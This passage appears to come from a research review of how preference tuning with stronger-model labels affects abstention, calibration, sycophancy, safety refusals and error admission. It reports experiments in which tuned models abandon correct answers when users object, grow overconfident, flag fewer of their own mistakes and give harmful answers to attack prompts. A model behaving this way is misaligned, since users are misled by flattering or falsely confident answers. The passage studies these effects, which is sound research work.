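This result is evidence against the idea that strength labels always make a student abstain less, but it covers only one kind of prompt. Moon also varied the threshold for the final checkpoint on 500 of the questions. With no scoring rule in the prompt, the model abstained on 12%. It abstained on 80% with a threshold of 50%, but on only 68% with a threshold of 90%, although a stricter threshold should lead to more abstention. The model was evidently reacting to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold's value. DPO may therefore have made the student more likely to abstain when the prompt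 mentions that option, without making it more likely to admit ignorance in ordinary conversation.

Calibration got worse over the same stages. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave to its chosen option, minus the share of questions it got right. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 86% is overconfident by 26 points. Olmo 3's overconfidence rose by 8 points during DPO. Strength labels probably don't explain the rise, because overconfidence also rose by 6 points in Tülu 3 and by more than 13 points in OLMo 2, which both learned from judge labels. Rescaling each model's probabilities by a single factor removed nearly all of the change. The models' confidence had become more extreme, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

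### Giving in when the user objects

Blank and colleagues tested the same three checkpoints for sycophancy, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After the model gave the correct answer, the user objected with one of eleven messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The table above shows how often the model then switched to a wrong answer. The rate more than doubled during DPO and hardly changed during reinforcement learning.

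To find the cause, they trained new students from the SFT checkpoint on separate parts of the data. The student trained on strength-labelled pairs gave in 38.1% of the time, and the one trained on judge-labelled pairs gave in 21.1% of the time. Their answers differed as well as their labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. A third student does isolate it, because it trained on the same strength-labelled pairs with the labels reversed, which made Qwen3 0.6B's answers the chosen ones. It gave in only 0.6% of the time.

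Qwen3 32B also gave in more often than Qwen3 0.6B on this test, 13.6% of the time compared with 0.6%. The student trained to prefer the larger model's answers became far more sycophantic than either. Geng and colleagues' bold-heading student similarly used more bold headings than its training examples did.

The student with reversed labels also answered only 39.3% of the full set of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 56.3% for the SFT checkpoint, partly because its answers were so long that it often reached the length limit before picking an option. But lost knowledge doesn't explain why it gave in so rarely, since the sycophancy test uses only questions that it answered correctly at first.

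The effect of DPO also depends on how the user objects. When the user said a particular wrong option was right, the SFT checkpoint already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the DPO checkpoint gave in 96.7% of the time.

### SmolLM3 and other models with the same generators

Hugging Face used the same pair of generators before Olmo 3 did. *SmolLM3* (2025) describes its 3-billion-parameter model, released that July, which can answer with or without written reasoning. For the reasoning mode, Hugging Face paired Qwen3 32B's answers, as the chosen ones, with Qwen3 0.6B's, as the rejected ones. For direct answers, it used the judge-labelled Tülu 3 pairs. It trained on both sets with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that it found more stable.

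Hugging Face reports better results in mathematics, science, coding and chat, and worse results on long documents, but it reports none on safety, calibration or abstention. In Moon's tests using the prompt with the 75% threshold, SmolLM3 abstained on 7% of questions after SFT and 12% after preference tuning. By the same calculation as for Olmo 3, nearly all of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers.

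Abstention rose by only one point in Tülu 3 at this stage and not at all in OLMo 2. So of the four recipes, the two that used strength labels had the larger increases. That may be a coincidence, because the recipes differ in many other ways. Moon also limited SmolLM3's replies to 256 tokens, so the test probably ran in the direct mode, whose pairs had judge labels.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) later followed Olmo 3's SFT and DPO procedure to turn its own pretrained models into assistants, using about 150,000 pairs. Anyone who reuses the pairs also inherits any propensity gaps in them.

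### Counting caution in the public pairs

Researchers can measure those gaps by comparing the rates of hedging, abstention and refusal in the chosen and rejected answers of the published pairs. It is still unknown whether Qwen3 32B or Qwen3 0.6B has the higher rates. If Qwen3 0.6B makes up answers where Qwen3 32B abstains, the strength labels could account for the extra abstentions that Moon found.

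A researcher would first separate the pairs by type of label and source of prompt, since a difference between chosen and rejected answers on medical questions could cancel an opposite difference on mathematics. A language model could then classify each answer without being shown which one was chosen, and a person could check a sample. Refusals of harmful requests should be counted separately from refusals of harmless ones, and in the Think data, the reasoning should be counted separately from the final answer. A longer chain of reasoning probably contains more phrases like "wait, maybe not", so strength labels could favour doubt in the reasoning while penalising it in the answer.

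The dataset is large enough to detect small gaps in abstention rates. With 125,000 strength-labelled pairs and abstention rates near 5%, chance would typically shift the measured gap by only about 0.1 percentage points. Estimates for smaller groups are less precise. The Instruct data includes 2,203 prompts from CoCoNot, a set of requests that a model should not simply comply with. If half of them have strength labels and each model abstains on about 30%, chance would typically shift the gap by 2 points.

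For prompts with known answers, the researcher should also count how often a wrong answer beats an abstention, and how often the reverse happens.

An earlier count on the same data shows how such a test can mislead. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer in the Instruct data agreed with the user's stated view. It found agreement in 5.93% of chosen answers and 6.41% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. These counts suggested that DPO would make the student slightly less sycophantic, but the student became much more so.

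So an even count would not show that the pairs are harmless. The researcher should also test both Qwen models on a separate set of unanswerable, harmful and harmless prompts, because testing the generators directly did give the right direction for sycophancy. Running the same test on the SFT and DPO checkpoints would show whether the student moved the way the gap predicts. To show that the labels caused the change, the researcher would have to train one more student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and another without the pairs whose answers differ in caution.

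## Safety training with a stronger model's answers as the chosen ones

*More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used only safety prompts, while safety prompts were a minority of those behind Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Using only safety prompts gave strength labels more opportunity to change how often a student refuses. Students trained to prefer a stronger model's answers to their own gave harmful answers far more often than students trained only on their own answers. But in the one case where the student's rate of harmful answers before training is known, training on GPT-4o's answers left that rate about the same, so the student seems to have failed to learn caution rather than lost it.

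### Seven sets of pairs

The students were six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Wang and colleagues first trained each student with SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They then took 10,000 prompts from the safety dataset, built seven sets of preference pairs for them, each in a different way, and trained each student on each set with DPO.

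Two of the sets used strength labels. The chosen answer came from GPT-4o or a larger model in the student's family, and the rejected answer came from the student. A third set also used the student's answer as the rejected one, but its chosen answer was the one people had preferred in the original dataset. Nobody compared the chosen answer with the rejected one in any of these three sets.

The other four sets used judge labels. One kept the original pairs, which people had labelled. For the other three, a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers. These answers came from the student alone, from a pool of six similar models, or from a pool of eleven that added GPT-4o and four larger models to those six.

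Wang and colleagues tested the students on 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is safer.

| Chosen over rejected | Label | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
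| Human-preferred answer over student's | Origin | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
| Larger model's answer over student's | Strength | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| GPT-4o's answer over student's | Strength | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Best over worst from six models | Reward model | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Original pairs | People | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
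| Best over worst from eleven models | Reward model | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Best over worst from the student | Reward model | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

With 100 prompts, chance typically shifts a rate near 50% by about 5 points, so the differences among the top three rows mean little. The gap between those rows and the bottom one is much too large to be chance, and it appears in all six students.

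The type of label may matter more than who wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues emphasize that a stronger model's answers work poorly as the chosen ones in safety training, but answers that people had preferred did just as badly when paired with the student's own. When a reward model chose the winner in pairs drawn from a pool of eleven models, including GPT-4o and the larger models, average attack success fell to 22%. Restricting the reward model to the student's own answers lowered it by only another 8 points. The comparison is imperfect because the pool also contained answers from other small models.

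The pattern was weaker in larger students. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, attack success was 23% for Llama 2 13B and 26% for Qwen2.5 14B, compared with 13% and 14% when they were trained on their own answers. With a larger open model's answers, it was 32% and 55%. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller students with 10,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, an older safety dataset, and again found that students trained on their own answers were the safest.

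None of this showed up on general benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues built the pairs from 10,000 general prompts instead, each student's average over five benchmarks varied by at most two points across the methods. On TruthfulQA, students trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to their own scored 4 to 11 points higher than those trained only on their own answers.

### Answers that are too easy to tell apart

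Wang and colleagues blame the difference in style between the chosen and rejected answers. When they trained a student to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With pairs made only from the student's answers, it fell slowly and stayed much higher. They conclude that the student learned to identify the chosen answer by its wording, which it could do without learning anything about harm.

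The DPO formula shows why a shortcut can stop other learning. Let $m$ be the gap between the two answers' scores, so that the loss is $-\log \operatorname{sigmoid}(m)$. The strength with which a pair pushes the gap wider is the slope of this loss,

$$\left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm}\right| = 1 - \operatorname{sigmoid}(m).$$

At the start of training, $m$ is zero and the slope is 0.5. Once $m$ reaches 5, the loss and the slope are both about 0.007, so the pair's effect on the student is roughly 75 times weaker than at first. If the student can reach $m = 5$ by making GPT-4o's style more likely and its own less likely, a pair in which GPT-4o refuses and the student complies will have almost no further effect on the student.

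Wang and colleagues measured how easily chosen answers could be told apart from rejected ones by training a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of an answer, to score chosen answers 1 and rejected ones 0. The two groups' scores clustered at opposite ends with almost no overlap when GPT-4o's answers were paired with the student's, but overlapped a good deal when the student wrote both answers.

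Wang and colleagues then compared the classifier's loss with attack success across the six students and the datasets. Attack success was high where the classifier separated the answers almost perfectly, lowest where it did moderately well, and higher again where it did poorly. They suggest that in the last case the two answers differed too little in safety, or the labels were too inconsistent, for the students to learn much.

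This is a correlation across datasets that also differ in their labels and authors, so it doesn't show that separability caused the failures. Wang and colleagues tried removing individual cues from the pairs that compared human-preferred answers with the student's. Attack success was 51% originally, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two sides, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these changes helped much, and the results don't show whether the answers became harder to tell apart.

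*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a trained classifier could tell which of five chatbots had written a text 97.1% of the time. It remained accurate when prompts controlled the length and format of the answers, and lost little accuracy when the words were shuffled. It did only slightly better than chance at telling apart samples from a single model with different sampling settings. When a model is trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers to its own, many clues therefore distinguish the two, and removing one leaves the rest. Those clues are mostly absent when the model being trained wrote both answers.

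Wang and colleagues' table allows a more direct comparison between the original pairs and a set that has the same prompts and also uses human-preferred answers as the chosen ones, but uses the student's answers as the rejected ones. Replacing the original rejected answers with the student's raised average attack success from 26% to 57%, so the chosen answers can't be the whole problem. The replacement made authorship a clue to which answer was chosen, but it may also have changed how many of the rejected answers were refusals.

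### Was caution lost or never learned?

Each of those changes could explain why the students were unsafe. If the rejected answers contained more refusals than the chosen ones, DPO would have taught the student to refuse less, as the hypothesis about strength labels predicts. If style was enough to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, the student would have learned little from refusals in the chosen answers, even if they were common. In both cases the student ends up less safe than one trained on its own answers, so comparing finished students can't show which explanation is right.

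Comparing a student with itself before DPO is more informative. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, call the drop in refusals "refusal erosion" and define it for a set of harmful prompts as

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}},$$

where $R$ is the share of prompts that the model refuses at each stage. A positive value means that the student lost caution it once had. A value near zero, in a student that refused little to begin with, means that it never learned much.

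Wang and colleagues report the starting point for one student, Llama 3.1 8B, in a separate experiment on repeated rounds of DPO. The table compares it with the results after training. The refusal-phrase rates come from a keyword count of expressions such as "I cannot" on the same test. The last column is from a test of IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, whereas DPO rewards an ever wider gap.

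| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success after DPO | Responses with a refusal phrase after DPO | Attack success after IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT student, before preference tuning | 56% | 18% | 56% |
| Human-preferred answer over student's | 64% | 13% | 47% |
| GPT-4o's answer over student's | 56% | 26% | 19% |
| Larger model's answer over student's | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Original pairs | 27% | 42% | 26% |
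| Best over worst from the student | 16% | 57% | 1% |

DPO on strength-labelled pairs didn't make this student less cautious. Attack success stayed the same or fell slightly, and refusal phrases became a little more common. Refusal erosion for the GPT-4o pairs was 18 − 26, or −8 points. Wang and colleagues also trained the student on these pairs with 20 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, and attack success was always between 53% and 57%. They take this as proof that the data caused the problem. It also means none of the 20 runs noticeably changed the student, although one of the same settings cut attack success to 16% when the student learned from its own answers.

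The IPO results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the labels penalised refusals, because IPO should then have made the student more harmful too. Instead, attack success fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-4o's answers and to 9% with the larger model's, compared with 26% with human labels. Wang and colleagues present the IPO results as confirming their conclusion, since the student's own answers still gave the best result, but the results also show that strength-labelled pairs can teach safety. It is unclear why they did so with IPO but not with DPO.

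Wang and colleagues did not count the refusals in the chosen or rejected answers. The best clue is that the SFT student used refusal phrases in only 18% of its test responses. If it behaved similarly on the training prompts, most of its rejected answers weren't refusals, and GPT-4o would have needed to refuse only about a fifth of the prompts to match it. The chosen answers therefore probably contained more refusals than the rejected ones, so the labels probably favored caution. This is a guess about one student. The other five have no published refusal rates from before this training, and some may have refused more.

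Counting refusal phrases is also an imperfect way to measure safety. After training on GPT-4o's answers, Llama 2 7B used these phrases in 36% of its responses, and attacks succeeded 53% of the time. After training on its own answers, it used them in 34%, but attacks succeeded only 10% of the time. A response can avoid harm by being vague, without saying "I cannot", and a harmful answer can begin with an apology. The safer students may therefore have learned some behavior other than refusal.

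### When training does and doesn't change refusals

No later study relevant to this result repeats Wang and colleagues' design, but several show that parts of the result can occur separately. Training can make a model less cautious. Lu and colleagues took two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last text used in their pretraining, and trained both on 60,000 judge-labelled pairs from a general dataset. Both versions had already learned to refuse during SFT, so the training could reduce their caution. Averaged over three tests, refusals of harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in one version and 24.0 in the other.

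Such a loss doesn't prove that the labels penalised refusals either, because it can also follow training that has no pairs in which a refusal could be the rejected answer. Lu and colleagues' models also refused less after reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) found in *When Do Model Internals Help?* that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions raised attack success from 2.7% to 43.6% in models that DPO had just made safe.

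Safety training can also fail to teach caution when no stronger model is involved. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The model generated the answers itself, and every training pair ranked a refusal above a harmful answer the model had given. By the end of DPO, the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

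Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO compares two given answers, whereas a model in use has to start a refusal on its own. The average score gap was 1.03 with $\beta$ at 0.1, so refusals had become about 30,000 times as likely as before, relative to the harmful answers. The model would still usually give a harmful answer if that answer was millions of times more likely to begin with. A model can therefore reach a near-perfect training score without changing its behaviour, even when all the training answers are in its own style. This makes low loss weaker evidence that a model has learned a stylistic shortcut. The test was very small, but safety training by SFT later raised refusals in the next version of the model from roughly 1–3% to 97%, on 218 requests.

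*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video company Bilibili, compares two sets of safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter model. In both sets, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected one was the model's own response. People wrote the refusals in one set, and the model wrote them in the other after being instructed to refuse. The human-written refusals made the model refuse too much and forget other abilities, while its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without these problems. This suggests that an outside author's style does not always hide the lesson about safety, since if it did, the human-written refusals should have had little effect. The report gives no figures for the comparison.

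The two results may be compatible. Every chosen answer in Bilibili's safety pairs was a refusal, so refusal predicted which answer was chosen as well as any trait of style did. GPT-4o's answers to 10,000 varied safety prompts would have been a mixture of refusals, warnings and ordinary help, so style would have predicted the chosen answer more reliably than refusal did.

DPO can also work with answers that the student didn't write. Guan and colleagues trained three chat models on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used. Other models had written both answers in each pair, and the labels were based on a judgement of the answers. Attack success fell from 41.1% to 2.7% on one jailbreak test and from 28.8% to 1.7% on another, but the rate at which the models declined harmless requests rose from 20.5% to 27.7%.

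Guan and colleagues started from finished chat models, whereas Wang and colleagues' students had been through only pretraining and one round of SFT. The only one of these students whose initial rate of harmful answers is known already answered more than half the test requests harmfully, so it had little caution to lose. The Tülu 3 student resisted about 90% of jailbreaks before DPO, which made it a better test of whether strength labels can make a model less cautious. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o was the only judge, particularly since a response rated 4 counted as safe.

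Two changes to Wang and colleagues' experiment would show which explanation is right. One is to drop the GPT-4o pairs in which only the student's rejected answer refuses, then train again. If the original pairs had been teaching the student not to refuse, the new student should be clearly safer. The other is to have a single model rewrite both answers in every original pair in the same style, without changing whether either one refuses. If differences in style had kept the student from learning to be safer, safety should improve even though the chosen and rejected answers contain as many refusals as before.

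## Hedging, calibration and admitted error after preference tuning

Most experiments on how preference tuning affects expressed doubt used labels from judges, and a few used labels based on known correct answers. Their findings about the training method also apply to strength labels, because the DPO loss is the same however the chosen answer was picked. Strength labels are assigned without anyone reading the answers, so the findings about judges' tastes don't carry over directly. A student can still pick up those tastes from the generators, which are usually preference-tuned chat models.

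### How judges score a hedged answer

A good judge would treat a hedge differently in a right answer and in a wrong one. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a reward model that knows the subject should rank four versions of an answer, where $r$ is the score:

$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct}).$$

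In this order, needless hedges lower an answer's rank and warranted ones raise it.

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including the one that led a public ranking, on mathematics, commonsense and general knowledge questions. The hedged answers opened with words such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the ideal order. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. The same models were also biased towards answers that agree with the user. Removing a single direction from a model's internal activity reduced the penalty on hedging, so the models seem to react largely to the wording itself.

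If a developer uses such a model to label preference pairs, it will usually rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged one. DPO then teaches the student to stop hedging its wrong answers, where users most need the hedge.

One of the five reward models, an older one from the open-source project OpenAssistant, had already shown this penalty in January 2024. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave it questions about capital cities and responses consisting only of an opening phrase, such as "I think it's". Plain phrases scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. Reward models of this type usually convert a score gap into a predicted preference with the sigmoid function also used in the DPO loss. With that conversion, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged phrases predicts that people would prefer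 the plain phrase 99.7% of the time.

People's actual choices depended much less on hedging. In the four datasets behind that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. The gap is about half a percentage point, so someone who guessed which text was chosen from hedging alone would be right 50.3% of the time. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators didn't favour displays of certainty. They disliked hedges a little, and the reward model seems to have turned that into a heavy penalty. The test may exaggerate the penalty, though, because the model scored phrases with no answer attached.

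Reward models show the same bias when answers state their confidence as a number. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of quality. It also reports that assistants expressed more unwarranted confidence after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before.

The hedges that judges penalise contain useful information. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine chat models to mark how certain they were, the models were right in 53% of their emphatic answers and 32% of their hedged ones. In a separate test, 25 people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but said they would look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. Dropping a hedge therefore makes readers more likely to rely on an answer, even if the model adds no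 claim of certainty.

### Confidence in probabilities and confidence in words

Calibration can refer to the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer, which users normally don't see, or to the confidence it states, in words or as a number. The two can differ, so a model might write "I think it was 1848" while giving "1848" a probability of 99%, or write "It was 1848" while giving it 50%.

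Preference tuning can change a model's stated confidence separately from the probabilities it assigns to answers. If hedged answers are repeatedly the rejected answers in the training pairs, DPO makes hedged wording rarer, which raises stated confidence. The probabilities can become more extreme even if no answer in the data contains a hedge.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain why DPO need not keep probabilities calibrated. The SFT loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, so representative data tends to produce calibrated confidence. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so minimizing it doesn't require probabilities to match those frequencies.

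An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a student faces many questions on which it can't decide between two dates, and the date it leans towards is right 60% of the time. If the student gives that date a probability of $p$, its average SFT loss is

$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.6$. Now suppose a developer turns the same questions into pairs, with the right date chosen and the wrong one rejected. The DPO loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. A score is $\beta$ times a change in log-probability, so at that point

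$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58. A student that started with a calibrated confidence of 60% ends up 98.9% confident but is still right only 60% of the time. Training usually stops well before this point, but the loss pushes the student towards it throughout.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the labels were made. With strength labels, the 60% would be how often the stronger model gave the favoured date when the two models gave different dates. The student would become overconfident in the same way, and if the stronger model tended to give the wrong date, the student would become more confident in that wrong date.

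### Probabilities before and after DPO

Tülu 3, which was trained on preference pairs labelled by GPT-4o, became more confident at each stage of training. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 22,267 short factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if the model gave its tokens an average probability of at least 95%. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

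| Tülu 3 8B | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning (Llama 3.1 8B) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Final, after reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

DPO raised the number of near-certain wrong answers from 258 to 621. It also added many more near-certain right answers, so much of the new confidence was justified. But about one in six of the near-certain answers it added was wrong, compared with one in twelve before DPO.

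These figures are better evidence of a change than of how overconfident the model is. Most answers were about three tokens long, and three tokens at 95% each give the whole answer a probability of only 86%, so a calibrated model could be wrong fairly often in this group. The counts are also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues report 63 near-certain errors for the pretrained model here but 38 and 23 for the same model in other tables.

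They also tested whether the widening gap in DPO causes such errors. An already tuned Mistral 7B made 1,615 near-certain errors before DPO and 1,630 after one pass through the pairs. After eight passes it made 2,409, and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap, so that a pair stopped affecting training once the student had separated its two answers far enough, the model made 1,559 such errors after eight passes and its accuracy stayed at 47.6%. This is good evidence that the unlimited gap does harm in long training. With a single pass, the cap made almost no difference to this model.

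The training recipe also matters. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured how often ten sampled answers to the same question were all alike, leaving no disagreement from which to estimate uncertainty. This happened on 4.0% of questions for Zephyr, another DPO-trained model, but on 0.5% for the final Tülu 3 model.

Ranking answers by model strength doesn't seem to prevent overconfidence. In Moon's tests, Olmo 3 became more overconfident during DPO, as did Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. But Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 share nearly the same post-training recipe, so this is closer to comparing two recipes than three.

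A controlled experiment by Xie and colleagues makes the evidence less clear-cut. They trained Qwen3 4B with either SFT or DPO on the same questions from seven tasks covering reading, common sense, news topics, trivia and mathematics. The labels came from correct answers. In the DPO pairs, the rejected answer was a random wrong option or, for trivia and mathematics, an empty string. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

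| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Calibration error fell after DPO, although in theory DPO induces overconfidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is already overconfident. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points, about two thirds as much as calibration error fell. The model had been through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident before the experiment, so the result doesn't show what DPO does to a calibrated student.

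Xie and colleagues compared DPO and SFT models on yes-or-no reading questions, sorting each model's answers into ten groups by confidence. In the second-lowest group, the DPO model's average confidence was 100%, but only 76% of its answers were right. The SFT model's average confidence in that group was 76%, and 75% of its answers were right. The DPO model's confidence was therefore almost no indication that about a quarter of its answers in this group were wrong.

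The average drop in AUROC came mostly from the mathematics task, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629, and the yes-or-no questions. AUROC held steady or rose on four of the seven tasks. An empty string is a poor example of a wrong solution, so pairs of written answers could give a different result.

### Stated confidence before and after tuning

Stated confidence also becomes less well calibrated over the whole course of tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares the pretrained and finished versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the average calibration error across the six models, with the finished versions tested in their normal chat format.

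| How the model's confidence was measured | Pretrained | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| A percentage the model stated | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| A phrase it picked, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Each row shows a loss of calibration, but the rows aren't comparable with each other. For stated confidence, the models had to rate all four options in turn, so a model that gave every option a high rating scored badly. The comparison also can't separate the effect of DPO from those of SFT and reinforcement learning, because it covers all training between pretraining and release.

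Stated confidence is unreliable partly because models rate their own answers too generously. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented an answer as the model's own, the model stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher on average than when they presented the same answer as the user's. The difference was 27 points when the model expressed its confidence in phrases instead of percentages.

The calibration of hedging words is harder to score than that of percentages because people disagree about what the words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. A change in hedging can therefore matter to readers without clearly changing measured calibration.

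DPO can also make a model's stated confidence more accurate if the labels reward that accuracy. In *LoVeC* (2025), GPT-4o checked the facts in long answers by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and labelled the pairs. The student trained on them with DPO became better calibrated, while a version trained with SFT remained severely overconfident. Labels that the Llama model produced for its own answers also worked well. DPO therefore doesn't inherently damage stated confidence, but labels based on model strength can't correct it in this way because they don't depend on whether the stated confidence was accurate.

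### Fewer admissions of error

A model can also express doubt by checking its finished answer and marking it wrong. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, tested this by having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve grade-school mathematics problems, then check each of its answers and mark it as pass or fail.

The same Llama model wrote all the training answers, and the labels came from the known solutions. One student was trained on pairs of solutions, with a right one chosen over a wrong one, and another on pairs of verdicts, with the accurate one chosen. Both runs were small, at about 119 steps of 16 pairs. The counts in the table can be recovered from the published percentages.

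| | Before DPO | DPO on solutions | DPO on verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 350 | 350 | 250 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Wrong answers the model flagged | 40 (67.8%) | 21 (44.7%) | 19 (46.3%) |
| Right answers the model flagged | 39 (13.4%) | 31 (10.2%) | 9 (4.3%) |
| Share of flags that were justified | 51% | 40% | 68% |

Both students admitted far fewer of their errors. Each drop is a little more than twice what chance would typically produce with so few errors, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

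The student trained on solutions also made 12 fewer errors, and the ones it stopped making may have been the easiest to notice. If the model used to flag all 12, it would still have flagged 28 of the remaining 47, or 60%. Better problem-solving could therefore explain at most about a third of the drop, if the other errors were much the same as before.

The student trained on verdicts is harder to classify as less honest. It flagged fewer answers, both right and wrong, but its flags became more reliable because false alarms fell by a larger proportion than justified flags. The mix of training pairs may explain the drop in flags. Llama gets most of these problems right, so if most of the answers in the pairs were also right, "pass" would usually have been the chosen verdict, and the student could have learned to prefer it in general. Nikazad and Ramanujan don't report the mix.

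If that is the cause, the student learned a habit from accurate labels through a propensity gap, as can happen with strength labels. Strength-labelled pairs also partly resemble the solution pairs that made this student less likely to admit error, because when only one answer in a strength-labelled pair is right, it is usually the stronger model's. Whether strength labels have the same effect remains untested.

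### Tuned models that abstain too much

Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, describe "Abstention Inflation", in which models abstain on questions they could have answered. They gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each with a statement to mark as true or false. Every statement was one or the other, but when they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

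They then removed the option and asked again about the statements on which a model had abstained. The models were right about 66% of the time. Since guessing would give 50%, this doesn't mean that they knew the answer in two thirds of the cases. If $k$ is the share of these answers that a model knew, and it guessed the rest, then

$$k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k) = 0.66,$$

which gives a $k$ of about 32%. Roughly a third of the abstentions were therefore needless in the strict sense, and the others may have reflected real doubt.

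Models chose a random word such as "Triangular" almost as often as "Unknown", and one explained that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Yet the models abstained selectively. They chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time when it was the correct answer, and the effect nearly disappeared on ordinary four-option questions.

Ling and colleagues trace the habit mainly to SFT. In three versions of Olmo 3 7B, adding the option raised the log-probability of "Unknown" in the last layers by 13.9 after SFT, 4.7 in the pretrained model and 0.6 in a version given only reinforcement learning after pretraining. They suggest that SFT examples don't distinguish abstaining because a question has no answer from abstaining because it is hard. They didn't test the DPO version, so their results don't show whether preference tuning strengthens or weakens the habit.

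*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Tülu 3 tended to get better at abstaining on unanswerable questions during both SFT and DPO in most of the scenarios tested. It got worse on questions that left out necessary information, mainly during SFT, and its abstention declined again during reinforcement learning. GPT-4o had rated honesty and truthfulness when labelling Tülu 3's preference pairs, so its labels may have rewarded abstention, even though reward models often penalise hedges.

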